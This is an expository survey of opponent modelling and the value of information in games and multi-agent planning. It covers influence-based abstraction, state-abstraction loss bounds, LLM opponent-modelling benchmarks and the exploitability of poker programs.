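A client who doesn't know the contractor's cost offers 60, which earns her 40. An offer of 40 would fail half the time and earn her only 30 on average. At 60, the contractor has an even chance of a profit of 20, which is enough to justify spending 5 on the visit. If she secretly knows his cost, she pays exactly that and earns 50 on average. But if he realises that she will know, he expects no profit and stays at home. The information therefore gains her 10 if she has it secretly and loses her 40 if he knows she will have it. A third party who knew the cost could prevent the deal by promising, in front of both of them, to tell her.

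The client can't solve the problem by promising to ignore what she knows. Once the contractor has made the trip and turns out to have a cost of 40, she gains 20 by offering 40 instead of 60, so he has no reason to believe her. A binding contract to pay 60 would restore her payoff of 40. The earlier argument that information cannot have a negative value relied on the modeller being free to act as if it had learned nothing. In this game, the contractor responds to the client's knowledge before she can do that.

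In a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses, extra information never hurts the player who receives it. Each such game has a value, which is the average payoff a player can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does. If she learns something about him, she can still play the policy that guaranteed this payoff. The guarantee holds against every possible opponent, including one who knows what she has learned. Her guarantee therefore cannot fall, and when both players play well, each gets exactly what they can guarantee. The client's 40 was not guaranteed in this way, because it depended on the contractor wanting the job, and her knowledge took away his reason to want it. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* proves that extra information still never hurts the player who receives it when each player has private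 information.

Getting information can still be risky, even if having it is not. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pursuer who can ask for the position of the agent it is chasing, but each request reveals the pursuer's own position and may get it shot. The chance of being shot is one half at a set distance, called the shooting radius, and one eighth at three times that distance. The pursuer therefore also keeps a model that estimates where the evader is now from where it was last seen, and how uncertain that estimate is. When the uncertainty is low, the pursuer can avoid a dangerous request. The paper defines the critical cost of information in such games as the highest charge per unit of time spent asking at which some equilibrium still leaves the pursuer with a payoff of at least zero.

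### What opponent models have been worth in experiments

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) compared the worth of an imperfect model of an opponent with that of a perfect one. The opponents were game-playing programs written by language models. First, another language model watched one of these programs play, could design test opponents for it, and tried to write a program that would choose the same actions. GPT-5 closed 72% of the behavioural gap between a simple starter program and the target, the best result among models using the benchmark's standard tools. The weakest model closed 34%.

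A challenger model then had to write a program that would beat the target, and could revise it over five rounds of 30 games. The challenger had either the rules alone, the rules and the recovered copy of the target, or the rules and the target's source code. Five language models each played against 20 targets from four games. On average, all five won most often with the source code, less often with the recovered copy, and least often with the rules alone.

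For GPT-5 the differences were small. It gained a good deal from the source code in the first round, but the gain shrank because GPT-5 challengers also learned from their results when they had only the rules. Weaker models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast barely improved from round to round without help, so the source code stayed valuable to them. This fits the definition of value of information, which counts only the improvement over what the modeller would have done without the information. If a player can soon learn how to win by studying its own results, a model of the opponent does little more than save it a few rounds.

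Rahmani and colleagues also found that challengers gained the most against targets they had struggled to beat with the rules alone. Part of this pattern may be an artefact. The gain is the win rate with information minus the win rate with the rules alone, so an unluckily low rules-only win rate makes the gain look larger. The design may also have affected the comparison between copies and source code. The 20 targets were the ones with the most faithful copies, so the experiment does not measure what a poor copy is worth. The instructions warned challengers against fragile exploits, which may have limited how much they could gain from the exact code. The targets never changed their behaviour, so they could not respond to challengers having information about them.

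One result from the copying stage seems at first to contradict Blackwell's theorem. Rahmani and colleagues gave some models short written descriptions of the target's apparent rules in place of the raw records of its play. They scored each copy by its average distance from the target's actions, where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. Descriptions usually made the copies worse, and GPT-5.4-mini's average distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35. But in Halite, a game in which a player commands many cells of a grid at once, all four models tested did better with the descriptions, and DeepSeek v4 Pro's distance fell from 0.52 to 0.20. The theorem applies to a modeller that makes the best possible use of whatever it has. A language model faced with long records may not manage this, so a summary can help it even though the summary contains less. (Halite results vary a lot between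 runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.)

An error in a model of another agent lowers the payoff only if it changes the choice. In the hide-and-seek game used by Xie and colleagues, each player picks one of two places, and wins or loses 1 per round. The seeker's best response depends only on which place the opponent is more likely to pick. Suppose the opponent picks the first place with probability 0.55. If the seeker forecasts 0.95, she is badly wrong but still picks the better place. If she forecasts 0.45, she is much closer to the truth but picks the worse place, which lowers her average payoff by 0.2 per round. For this decision, knowing whether the probability is above or below one half is worth as much as knowing it exactly.

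In the same study, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's actual belief about its next move. This raised its expected payoff by 0.19 per round compared with relying on its own estimate (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27). The actual beliefs raised the payoff by 0.30 per round compared with randomly shuffled ones, so the model was using their content and not just reacting to an extra line in the prompt. These figures come from 54 decisions in six recorded matches, where the opponent could not adapt to GPT-5.4's choices. In 24 other matches, GPT-5.4 had to infer the beliefs without help, and its estimates had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the error from always answering "fifty-fifty".

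Xie and colleagues also trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to forecast the opponent's moves. Its mean squared error was 0.012 when it was given the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it had to infer them from the history of play. Training on examples that left out these details half the time reduced the error when it had only the history by about a third, but forecasts of the simplest of the belief-tracking opponents got worse. They did not test these forecasters in live play, so they did not measure how much knowing the opponent's type affects payoffs in this case.

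Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, gave a learning program a model of its opponent under varying conditions. In their game, two players race to collect food on a small grid, and fog hides everything more than two cells away (thick fog) or five (thin fog). They trained two versions of the program, one of which also received a heat map of where the opponent was probably heading, produced by a network trained on where opponents actually ended up. On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, two equally good players would collect 3.5 each. The table shows how many more pieces the version with the heat map collected on that map, in the settings where training went well. Each figure is a mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

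| Opponent | Thick fog | Thin fog |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest food | +0.64 ± 0.20 | +0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Picks food at random | +0.31 ± 0.31 | +0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Sees everything and blocks the learner | +0.12 ± 0.39 | +0.02 ± 0.09 |

The heat map helped little against the blocking opponent. Petran and Edelkamp attribute this to the opponent going wherever the learner is going, which the learner already knows. The other opponents go where the food is, and the fog often hides which piece they have chosen. The heat map also helped little on a second map, because its five pieces of food are close together and a player who loses the race to one can easily reach another. On that map, it added at most 0.23 pieces wherever the version without it had learned to play well.

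To find out how the heat map helped, Petran and Edelkamp blanked it after training. In thick fog, against the opponent that goes for the nearest food, the program then collected 2.23 pieces instead of 3.33, fewer than the version that had never had a heat map. In thin fog the drop was smaller, from 3.50 to 3.02, which is consistent with the program relying less on the heat map when it could see more. Part of each drop may come from the blank input itself, which the program had not encountered in training.

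In settings where the version without a heat map trained badly, the heat map added as much as 1.50 pieces, and more than half of that advantage (0.84) remained when the heat map was blanked. In those settings, the opponent model had mostly helped the program learn to play and was less important for choosing moves afterwards. The heat map also summarises past observations that the other version never received, so some of its benefit may come from better memory rather than from knowing the opponent's goal.

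## What summary of other agents is enough to plan by?

A heat map of where an opponent is probably heading can improve a player's choices and still leave out something the player needs. An agent that plans alone can avoid this problem, because its belief about the state of the world is a sufficient statistic. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, it revises its belief $b$ as follows:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o\mid a,s')\,\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

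Here $T$ is the probability that the action takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. The agent can compute the new belief from the old one, its latest action and its latest observation, without using earlier actions or observations.

A modeller that knows the policies of the agents around it can treat them as part of the environment and find a best response by solving an ordinary POMDP. But a policy can depend on everything the agent has done and seen, so the hidden state must include the other agents' entire histories. An agent with 4 actions and 20 possible observations can have 80 different histories after one step and 512,000 after three.

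Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, compare modelling other agents in full to carrying a table with someone and having to reason about the inner workings of their brain and every image they see. Their alternative, *influence-based abstraction*, keeps only the other agents' effect on the modeller's own part of the problem. A waiter, for example, may need to know how long the cook will take, but not how the cook prepares the food.

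### Replacing a robot with a probability

Their running example is House Search, in which two robots look for an object such as a remote control. At each step, a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring room, and it may detect the target if the target is in the same room. Moving uses energy, and the robots may be penalised for each step on which they don't find the target. When either robot detects the target, both learn of it immediately. Robot 2 is the modeller and knows robot 1's policy.

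Robot 2 first lists its *local variables*, which must include everything that directly affects its observations or rewards. Here they are its own location, the target's location, and whether anyone has found the target. Robot 2 doesn't have to see all of them. For example, it doesn't know where the target is.

Next, it looks for links from the rest of the problem into this list. The only link is from robot 1's location, which affects whether the target gets found, so that location is the *influence source*. Robot 1's plans and past observations matter to robot 2 only because they help determine where robot 1 is.

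Robot 2 then needs to predict the source from its local history. It looks for a *d-separating set* $D$, a part of that history such that, once $D$ is known, the rest adds no information about the source or about the past of the agent behind it. Efficient algorithms can find a minimal set of this kind from a diagram of which variables affect which. In House Search, $D$ contains the past values of all three local variables.

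To see why the past matters, suppose robot 1 is equally likely to have gone to the kitchen or the study, stays there, and detects a target in its room with probability 0.8 per step. If the target is in the kitchen and nobody has found it after one step, the probability that robot 1 is in the kitchen falls from 0.5 to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The set also includes robot 2's own route, because robot 2 also affects whether the target is found.

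The *influence* $I(u\mid D)$ is the probability of each value $u$ of the source, given $D$. Robot 2 uses it to average the source out of its predictions. If $x$ is the current local state, $a$ its action and $x'$ the next local state, then

$$\Pr(x'\mid x,D,a)=\sum_u \Pr(x'\mid x,a,u)\,I(u\mid D).$$

If robot 2 is in another room, the chance that someone finds the target on the next step is 0.17 × 0.8, or about 0.13. The model no longer includes robot 1 and is now a smaller POMDP whose states consist of $x$ and $D$.

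The client from the earlier example can do the same with her contractor. She doesn't know his policy, but she can treat his type as another hidden variable outside her local problem. Her record of jobs and outcomes is then the d-separating set. After five perfect small jobs, the influence on a large job is a 1.2% chance that he defects and another 1.2% chance that he fails through carelessness.

### Why the best response is still exact

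Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best policy in the small model earns exactly as much as the best policy in the full one. In the full model, the modeller's belief covers its local state $x$, the outside variables $y$ and the other agents' histories $h$. Including $D$, one can split this belief into two factors:

$$b(x,D,y,h)=b(x,D)\;b(y,h\mid x,D).$$

In general, both factors could depend on everything the modeller has observed. But by the definition of $D$, once $D$ is known, those observations give no further information about the influence sources or the histories that produce them. The relevant part of the second factor is therefore the same whatever else the modeller has observed, so the modeller can compute it before it starts. The influence contains exactly this part, so both models assign the same probability to every next local state.

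Rewards and observations depend only on local variables, so they are also the same in both models. On the last step, an action's value is its expected reward, which is the same in both. On earlier steps, an action's value is its expected reward plus the expected value of what follows. Working backwards from the last step shows that these values are the same too.

The influence doesn't depend on what the modeller wants. Robot 2 has to plan again if its movement penalties change, but it can reuse the influence as long as its rewards still depend only on the same local variables. A list of models shortened by utility equivalence may not remain valid after such a change.

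### When the summary is small

An exact summary is not always short, but it can be. In another example from Oliehoek and colleagues, a rover crosses a planet while a satellite decides whether to use battery power to compute a route for it. The satellite affects the rover only by sending a plan, and a plan stays available once sent. The rover can therefore reduce the relevant history to one number, the time the plan arrived.

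The table gives the number of possible states after three steps, calculated from their formulas with ten locations and, for the satellite, five battery levels.

| Problem | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Rover and satellite | 100,000 | 50 |
| House Search | 1.02 billion | 1.6 billion |
| House Search with a stationary target, known starting points and reliable moves | 640,000 | 3,200 |

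In the unrestricted House Search, the local model is larger than the full one because it stores the past locations of both the target and robot 2. Replacing an agent with a summary helps only if the history needed to predict that agent is compact.

Computing the influence on the rover still requires tracking what the satellite may have seen. That means about 5,000 hidden states after three steps, and the number grows tenfold with each further step, but this work no longer multiplies with the number of rover locations. If the satellite follows a simple policy with only a few internal states, tracking it takes much less computation.

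The influence is valid only for the policies used to compute it. If robot 1 starts to favour the study, robot 2 has to compute the influence again. Robot 2 can skip this if a change of policy leaves the influence the same. The satellite might save power for its own use or for another rover, but if its chance of sending a plan at each step is unchanged, the first rover can plan as before. Some planners for teams use this fact to search over possible influences instead of policies, and they have been orders of magnitude faster on certain kinds of problem.

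The method can still work when the counterpart learns. A policy maps histories to actions, so a known learning rule is also a policy. But the d-separating set may then have to include whatever the counterpart learns from, which can make it very large.

### Learning the influence from samples

The number of possible local histories usually grows exponentially with time, so computing the influence exactly is often impractical. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) studies what happens if a modeller learns an approximation instead. The modeller simulates the whole problem a limited number of times, trains a neural network to predict the influence sources from the local history, and plans with the predictions.

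Let $\hat I$ be the learned influence, $h$ the number of steps and $|R|$ the size of the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. If the modeller can observe all of its local variables, the value loss satisfies

$$L \le 2h^2|R|\,\max_{t,d}\,\lVert I_t(\cdot\mid d)-\hat I_t(\cdot\mid d)\rVert_1 .$$

The last factor is the sum of the differences between the true and predicted probabilities, at the time $t$ and local history $d$ where this sum is largest. The proof starts from a known bound on the loss from planning with inaccurate transition probabilities. It then shows that the modeller's predictions about its next local state are off by no more than its predictions about the sources. Most other bounds for abstractions require the merged states to behave similarly, but this one allows the modeller to remove whole variables that strongly affect what happens next.

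The bound is weak for long problems. The total payoff lies between $-h|R|$ and $h|R|$, so no policy can lose more than $2h|R|$, and the bound exceeds that maximum loss once the worst error is above $1/h$. Over 100 steps, the bound is uninformative if a yes-or-no prediction is off by just over half a percentage point.

The bound depends on the worst error over all local histories, but training reduces the network's average error, measured by cross-entropy. Congeduti and colleagues argue that a low average will imply a low maximum in many problems. It may not if some histories are rare. If the predictions are perfect except after one history in a thousand, where they are completely wrong, the average error is 0.002 and the maximum is 2, the largest possible. A history that was rare in the simulations can also become common once the modeller acts on its plan. This would happen to a client who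 collected her data mostly from small jobs and then acted on the conclusion that large ones were safe.

Congeduti and colleagues tested the method on the rover problem, a traffic light in a system of four connected intersections, and a team of two firefighters protecting three houses. They collected data with a random policy and saved the network's predictions at several stages of training. For each stage, they computed the best policy given those predictions and ran it in the full problem.

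In all three problems, the policies improved as the prediction error fell. The rover was close to its optimal payoff after six passes through the training data, at about the point where the network stopped improving much. These results suggest that the average error is a useful guide in practice. But they compare earlier and later stages of training, and one would expect both prediction and payoff to improve as training continues. They are weaker evidence that the average error could be used to pick the better of two fully trained networks.

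Sometimes a very crude summary of other agents' influence is enough. Oliehoek and colleagues describe earlier work in which planners solved small versions of a team problem, ignoring the actual influence of the other agents, and then combined the solutions. In some cases the combined solution was essentially optimal for teams of more than 50 agents.

### Counting a crowd

In a large group, it often matters how many agents do something but not which ones. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) gives the example of a protest with peaceful and disruptive protestors, and calls these two kinds of agent *frames*. If swapping the actions of any two agents of the same frame never changes the rewards, the observations or what happens next, the modeller can replace the list of who did what with the number of agents in each frame who took each action.

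For $n$ agents of one frame with $k$ actions each, the number of joint actions falls from $k^n$ to

$$\binom{n+k-1}{k-1}.$$

If 10 agents each choose among 3 actions, there are 59,049 joint actions but only 66 possible counts of how many agents take each action. With 100 agents there are 5,151 possible counts, while the number of joint actions has 48 digits. Counting actions separately for each frame makes the summary longer. If five of the ten agents are peaceful and five are disruptive, each group has 21 possible counts, which gives 441 combinations.

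The modeller usually can't observe the counts, so it has to predict them. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) studies agents that fight fires together. There, the modeller solves its model of every other agent and uses the resulting policies to estimate how likely each count is. If the agents choose independently, it can compute these probabilities by adding one agent at a time, without listing all the joint actions.

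Counts describe what a crowd does to the world, but they may not be enough to predict what it will do next. If one firefighter has seen that a fire is spreading and nine have not, the modeller may need to remember which one has seen it. Counts also fail if one agent can do something the others can't. If one of ten guards is absent, the count is the same whoever is missing, but the consequences are different if the absent guard has the only key.

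Oliehoek and colleagues point out that a count can also serve as a local variable in influence-based abstraction. A driver whose journey time depends on the number of cars on a road can include that number in her local problem and leave out the individual drivers.

### How much a capable agent must keep

All these methods show how much a modeller can leave out, but researchers have also studied what it must keep. The best-known result is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970 in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

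*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains that the theorem itself proves only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that this function could assign the same action to every state. By that standard, a client who inspects every job has a model of her contractors, even if she knows nothing about them.

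Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result for agents that cope with change. If an agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to its environment, one can use its choices to reconstruct an approximate causal model, which describes which variables affect which and how strongly. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

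The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose there is a known probability $q$ that someone has replaced the client's usual contractor with one who is certain to steal the deposit on a large job. She hands the job over when $q$ is small and inspects when $q$ is large. If she switches at $q = 0.0065$, an observer who knows her payoffs can work out that she values handing a large job to her usual contractors at 77. Varying the circumstances in other ways would reveal more of what she knows.

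The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff, although Richens and Everitt expect one could remove this assumption. If the agent performs slightly worse than optimally, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

Richens and colleagues consider agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, and the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They offer the agent choices between two incompatible subgoals, and its choice indicates which one is more likely to succeed. From enough such choices, one can estimate the probability $P$ of any transition from one state to another with an error of at most

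$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 subgoals, and 0.03 if it can handle 501. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell at a similar rate even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But an agent whose goals concern only the next state doesn't need a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it always makes the best choice.

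Neither theorem is about models of other agents, so applying them to such models is an inference. If the counterpart follows a fixed policy, the modeller can treat it as part of the environment. A modeller that achieves many long-term goals in that environment should then have learned how the counterpart's behaviour changes the world. It need not have learned the counterpart's motives, because the theorem concerns only the probabilities of what happens next. The argument fails if the counterpart acts on memories or intentions that the modeller can't see, because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the whole state of the environment.

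Even where the argument applies, the agent may be ignorant of rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the same agent with 51 subgoals can have an error of up to 0.021. It could therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred event, such as betrayal by a usually reliable counterpart, as impossible without violating the bound.

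## What does it cost to merge situations that differ?

A modeller that treats a 1% chance of betrayal as zero makes a prediction error of one percentage point. The effect of this error depends on the payoffs, and for a single decision we can calculate the largest loss it could cause.

### A bound for one decision

Let $p(y)$ be the true probability that the counterpart takes action $y$, and $\hat p(y)$ the probability that the model gives to it. The *total variation distance* between the two is

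$$\delta = \tfrac12 \sum_y |p(y)-\hat p(y)|.$$

Let $\delta$ be the amount of probability that would have to move between actions to make the prediction match the truth, and let $R$ be the highest payoff the modeller could receive minus the lowest. Moving that much probability changes the expected payoff of any choice $x$ by at most $\delta R$, so $|U(x) - \hat U(x)| \le \delta R$, where $U(x)$ is the true expected payoff and $\hat U(x)$ is the predicted one.

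Now let $x^*$ be the best choice and $\hat x$ the one that looks best to the modeller. Then

$$U(x^*) \le \hat U(x^*) + \delta R \le \hat U(\hat x) + \delta R \le U(\hat x) + 2\delta R.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat x$ looks at least as good as $x^*$. The value loss is therefore at most $2\delta R$. The factor of 2 appears because the model can undervalue the best choice while overvaluing another.

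The client's payoffs on a large job run from −1,000 to +100, so $R = 1{,}100$. If she forgets the conditional contractors and counts them as careful, $\delta = 0.01$, and the bound on her loss is 22 per job, more than a quarter of the 77 she earns on average. But she loses nothing, because handing over is her best choice even though she overvalues it by 11, at 88 instead of 77. Inspection pays the same whoever does the work, so forgetting the conditional contractors does not affect her estimate of it. Her loss therefore could not exceed 11 even if inspection paid more.

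She could lose the full 22 if both of her options depended on the contractor. Suppose she had to bet on which of two things he will do, winning 100 if right and losing 1,000 if wrong. The true chances are 49% and 51%, but her model gives 50% to each, and she bets on the less likely one. On average she ends up 22 worse off than she would have with the other bet.

To guarantee a loss of at most 1 per large job, she would need $\delta$ to be no more than 1 in 2,200. If defections were independent, she would have to see about 6,600 large jobs without a defection before she could be 95% confident that they were this rare.

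### Five ways to merge states

Over a series of decisions, a modeller can also save work by treating different situations as one. Most of the theory concerns a single agent in a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP whose state the agent can see. If a counterpart follows a fixed policy, the modeller can include the counterpart's condition in the state. The *value* of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. The *optimal* value assumes that the agent follows the best policy afterwards.

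Li, Walsh and Littman organised the ways of merging states into a hierarchy in 2006. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises it in a table, ordered from the strictest test to the most permissive.

| The agent merges states that share | Does planning with the merged states give an optimal policy? | Does learning by trial and error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each merged state | Yes | Yes |
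| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The optimal value of every action | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but the estimated values may never settle |
| The best action | Not always | Not always |

The strictest test for merging states preserves a working model of the environment, so the agent can use the merged states to predict the results of any policy. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) calls this test model-irrelevance or bisimulation. More permissive tests preserve only what the agent needs to act well, and they usually merge more states.

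Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that walks through a small grid. The state also includes a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values. The agent can advance the counter for a penalty of 1, or advance the colour for a penalty that rises with the colour's number, but neither helps it reach the goal. If the agent preserves the optimal value of every action, it can ignore the counter but must track the colour, because the colour affects the value of advancing the colour, even though the agent should never do that. If it preserves only the best action and that action's value, it can ignore both. With $d = 100$, the number of combinations to track at each location falls from 10,000 to 100 and then to 1. If the agent preserves the best action but not its value, it can also ignore its vertical position, but planning with the remaining information gives a worse policy.

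The client can have the same problem. Suppose she can find a contractor for a large job through either of two brokers. One charges 10 and sends a careful contractor, so handing over the job is worth 100. The other charges nothing and sends contractors who fail on 10% of jobs, so handing over is worth 80. Inspection is worth 70, so handing over is best in both cases. If she merges the two cases because the best action is the same, and values the merged case at the average of 90, she will expect to net 90 with the free broker and 80 with the other. She would actually net 80 with the free broker and 90 with the other, so choosing the free broker costs her 10 per job.

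These tests also assume that the agent can see which state it is in. On large jobs, the test in the fourth row would merge careless and conditional contractors. This merge misled the client earlier into inspecting everyone, because she could not see a contractor's type. Comparing the optimal values of all actions would have kept the two types separate, since handing over is far worse with a conditional contractor than with a careless one.

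### When values are only nearly equal

In many environments no two states are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow an agent to merge states if the optimal value of every action differs by at most $\varepsilon$. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1. The agent then effectively looks ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and this is also the largest total reward it can get. Abel and colleagues prove that, from any state,

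$$L \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof extends the argument for a single decision. Averaging over the merged states introduces an error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, and these errors can add up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the value of an action. The agent may undervalue the best action and overvalue another, each by up to that amount, so it can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in one choice. It can make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

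The table shows the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

| Discount factor | Steps ahead | Largest possible total reward | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Looking ten times further ahead multiplies the largest possible reward by 10 and the bound by 100. In the last row, the bound is twice the largest possible reward, so it rules nothing out. The bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is less than $(1-\gamma)/2$.

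Abel and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for merging states with nearly the same rewards and transition probabilities, even though the exact version of that test is the strictest. The guarantee is weaker because many small differences in transition probabilities can add up. With 100 states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and differences of up to 0.001, their bound on the lost reward is about 180, although the total reward cannot exceed 10.

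Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues ran their experiments with $\gamma = 0.95$, where the bound becomes uninformative at $\varepsilon = 0.025$. In a simulation of a taxi that has to deliver a passenger, merging with $\varepsilon$ close to that value reduced the number of states and cost nothing. With larger values, performance dropped suddenly, which Abel and colleagues attribute to the taxi having a single goal. Once it loses the information it needs to get there, it earns no reward at all. In a problem with 100 states and random transitions, many policies were nearly as good as the best one, so performance declined gradually. (They solved each problem in full before merging its states, so the experiments show how much compression is possible and not how to find it cheaply.)

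These bounds assume that the environment does not react to the modeller. Two states may have nearly the same value because of how another agent usually behaves in them. If that agent notices that the modeller treats the two states alike, it can change its behaviour in one of them.

### Merging hands in poker

Two-player poker is convenient for studying this problem because it is zero-sum and players act without seeing each other's cards. The usual measure of a strategy is its *exploitability*, which is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent's best response. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

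Some merges lose nothing that matters to the decision. Before any shared cards appear in Texas Hold'em, the ace and king of hearts are worth exactly as much as the ace and king of spades. Ignoring such differences reduces the 1,326 possible starting hands to 169. *Lossless Abstraction of Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007) proves for a class of card-like games that one can easily convert any equilibrium of a game reduced in this way into an equilibrium of the original. The paper's algorithm, GameShrink, repeats such merges until none remain. Lossless abstraction made it possible to solve Rhode Island Hold'em, a simplified poker game with a tree of 3.1 billion nodes.

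Larger games remain too big to solve even after merging everything that can be merged without loss. No-limit Texas Hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, can have more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Programmers therefore also group hands that are similar but not equivalent, and allow only a few bet sizes. They solve this smaller game and use its strategy in the real one, so all the hands in a group are played the same way. The smaller game usually restricts both players, so the simplified opponent in it cannot tell certain hands apart or make certain bets.

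### When a finer abstraction plays worse

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested the common assumption that a finer abstraction gives a stronger strategy. They used Leduc Hold'em, a game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card and bets, then a shared card appears and the players bet again. The game is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The table shows exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

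| What the player distinguishes | What the modelled opponent distinguishes | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| King, or queen/jack | King, or queen/jack | 272.2 |
| King, queen, jack | King, queen, jack | 359.9 |
| Everything | King, queen, jack | 491.0 |
| No private card before the shared one | Everything | 219.3 |
| King, queen, jack | Everything | 55.2 |

Except where the table says "everything", a player sees only whether the shared card pairs its private card, not what the shared card is. Separating queens from jacks for both players made the strategy about a third more exploitable. Giving the player full information while leaving the opponent simplified made it even more exploitable. The player did better when it ignored its own card for the whole first round, as long as its model of the opponent was complete.

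Restrictions on betting had similar effects. In a no-limit version of the game, a strategy from a model that allowed both players only all-in bets lost up to 238.0. Adding pot-sized bets to the model raised the maximum loss to 373.3, but allowing four bet sizes reduced it to 94.0.

Waugh and colleagues explain the cause with a smaller game. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown.

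| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player can guarantee an average of 5.33 by playing B eight times out of nine. Suppose her model includes only B and c. She plays B, which guarantees her 5. If she adds A to the model, she switches to it because it earns 8 against c. The extra option leads her to exploit a weakness that only the modelled opponent has, since a real opponent can play d and leave her with 0.

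Adding an option to the modelled opponent can also hurt the player who relies on the model. If the model allows the opponent only a and b, she has a range of strategies that are equally good in the model, and the worst of them guarantees her 3.75 in the full game. If the model also allows c, her only equilibrium strategy is to play B with probability 6/11, which guarantees her 3.27. Adding c makes B look worse, but the model still omits d, the option that makes playing A dangerous.

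Waugh and colleagues calculated the least exploitable equilibrium of the abstract game to check whether the modeller had only picked an unlucky one. For the abstraction that separates all three ranks, this equilibrium was still exploitable for 357.7, so the coarser abstraction remained better.

Waugh and colleagues also prove that refining the player's own side never increases exploitability if the model represents the opponent in full. A strategy guarantees the same payoff in such a model as in the real game, so a finer abstraction only adds strategies to choose from. But a full model of the opponent is usually too large to solve. They did not design Leduc Hold'em to produce these failures, and they expect them to be common in larger games. They also note that the program with the largest abstract game had won the annual computer poker competition roughly every year, so refinement may still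 help on average.

### How much could poker programs lose?

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much real programs could lose at no-limit Texas Hold'em. Finding the best response to a program in the full game would have taken too much computation, so they used a simpler opponent. This opponent was given the program's strategy and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand the program might hold. It then chose each bet as if nobody would bet again afterwards. A perfect opponent would win at least as much, so the winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

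The table gives the highest estimate for each program in thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.)

| Strategy | Loses at least |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Against an opponent who knows their strategies, all four programs would lose much less by folding every hand. Most of the losses came from merging cards. The opponent won between 2,597 and 4,040 per hand when it could bet only the size of the pot or everything it had. The programs' own models nearly always include those bets, so these losses did not come from misreading unfamiliar bets.

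Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that merged no cards but modeled very few bet sizes. An opponent who used only those sizes could win at most 90. An opponent who also used other sizes won 2,403, because the program had to treat each unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes in its model. Keeping all the cards distinct had left the program no room to represent bet sizes well.

These figures describe the worst case, and few opponents know a program's whole strategy. In the 2016 competition, Slumbot lost only 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the winner. It also beat Act1, although Act1 was less exploitable. Libratus, which beat four top professionals, also used abstraction, but it solved parts of the game in more detail as it played and refined its set of bets. A compressed model of an opponent can therefore be good enough against strong players who are not looking for its weaknesses.

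### What a guarantee requires

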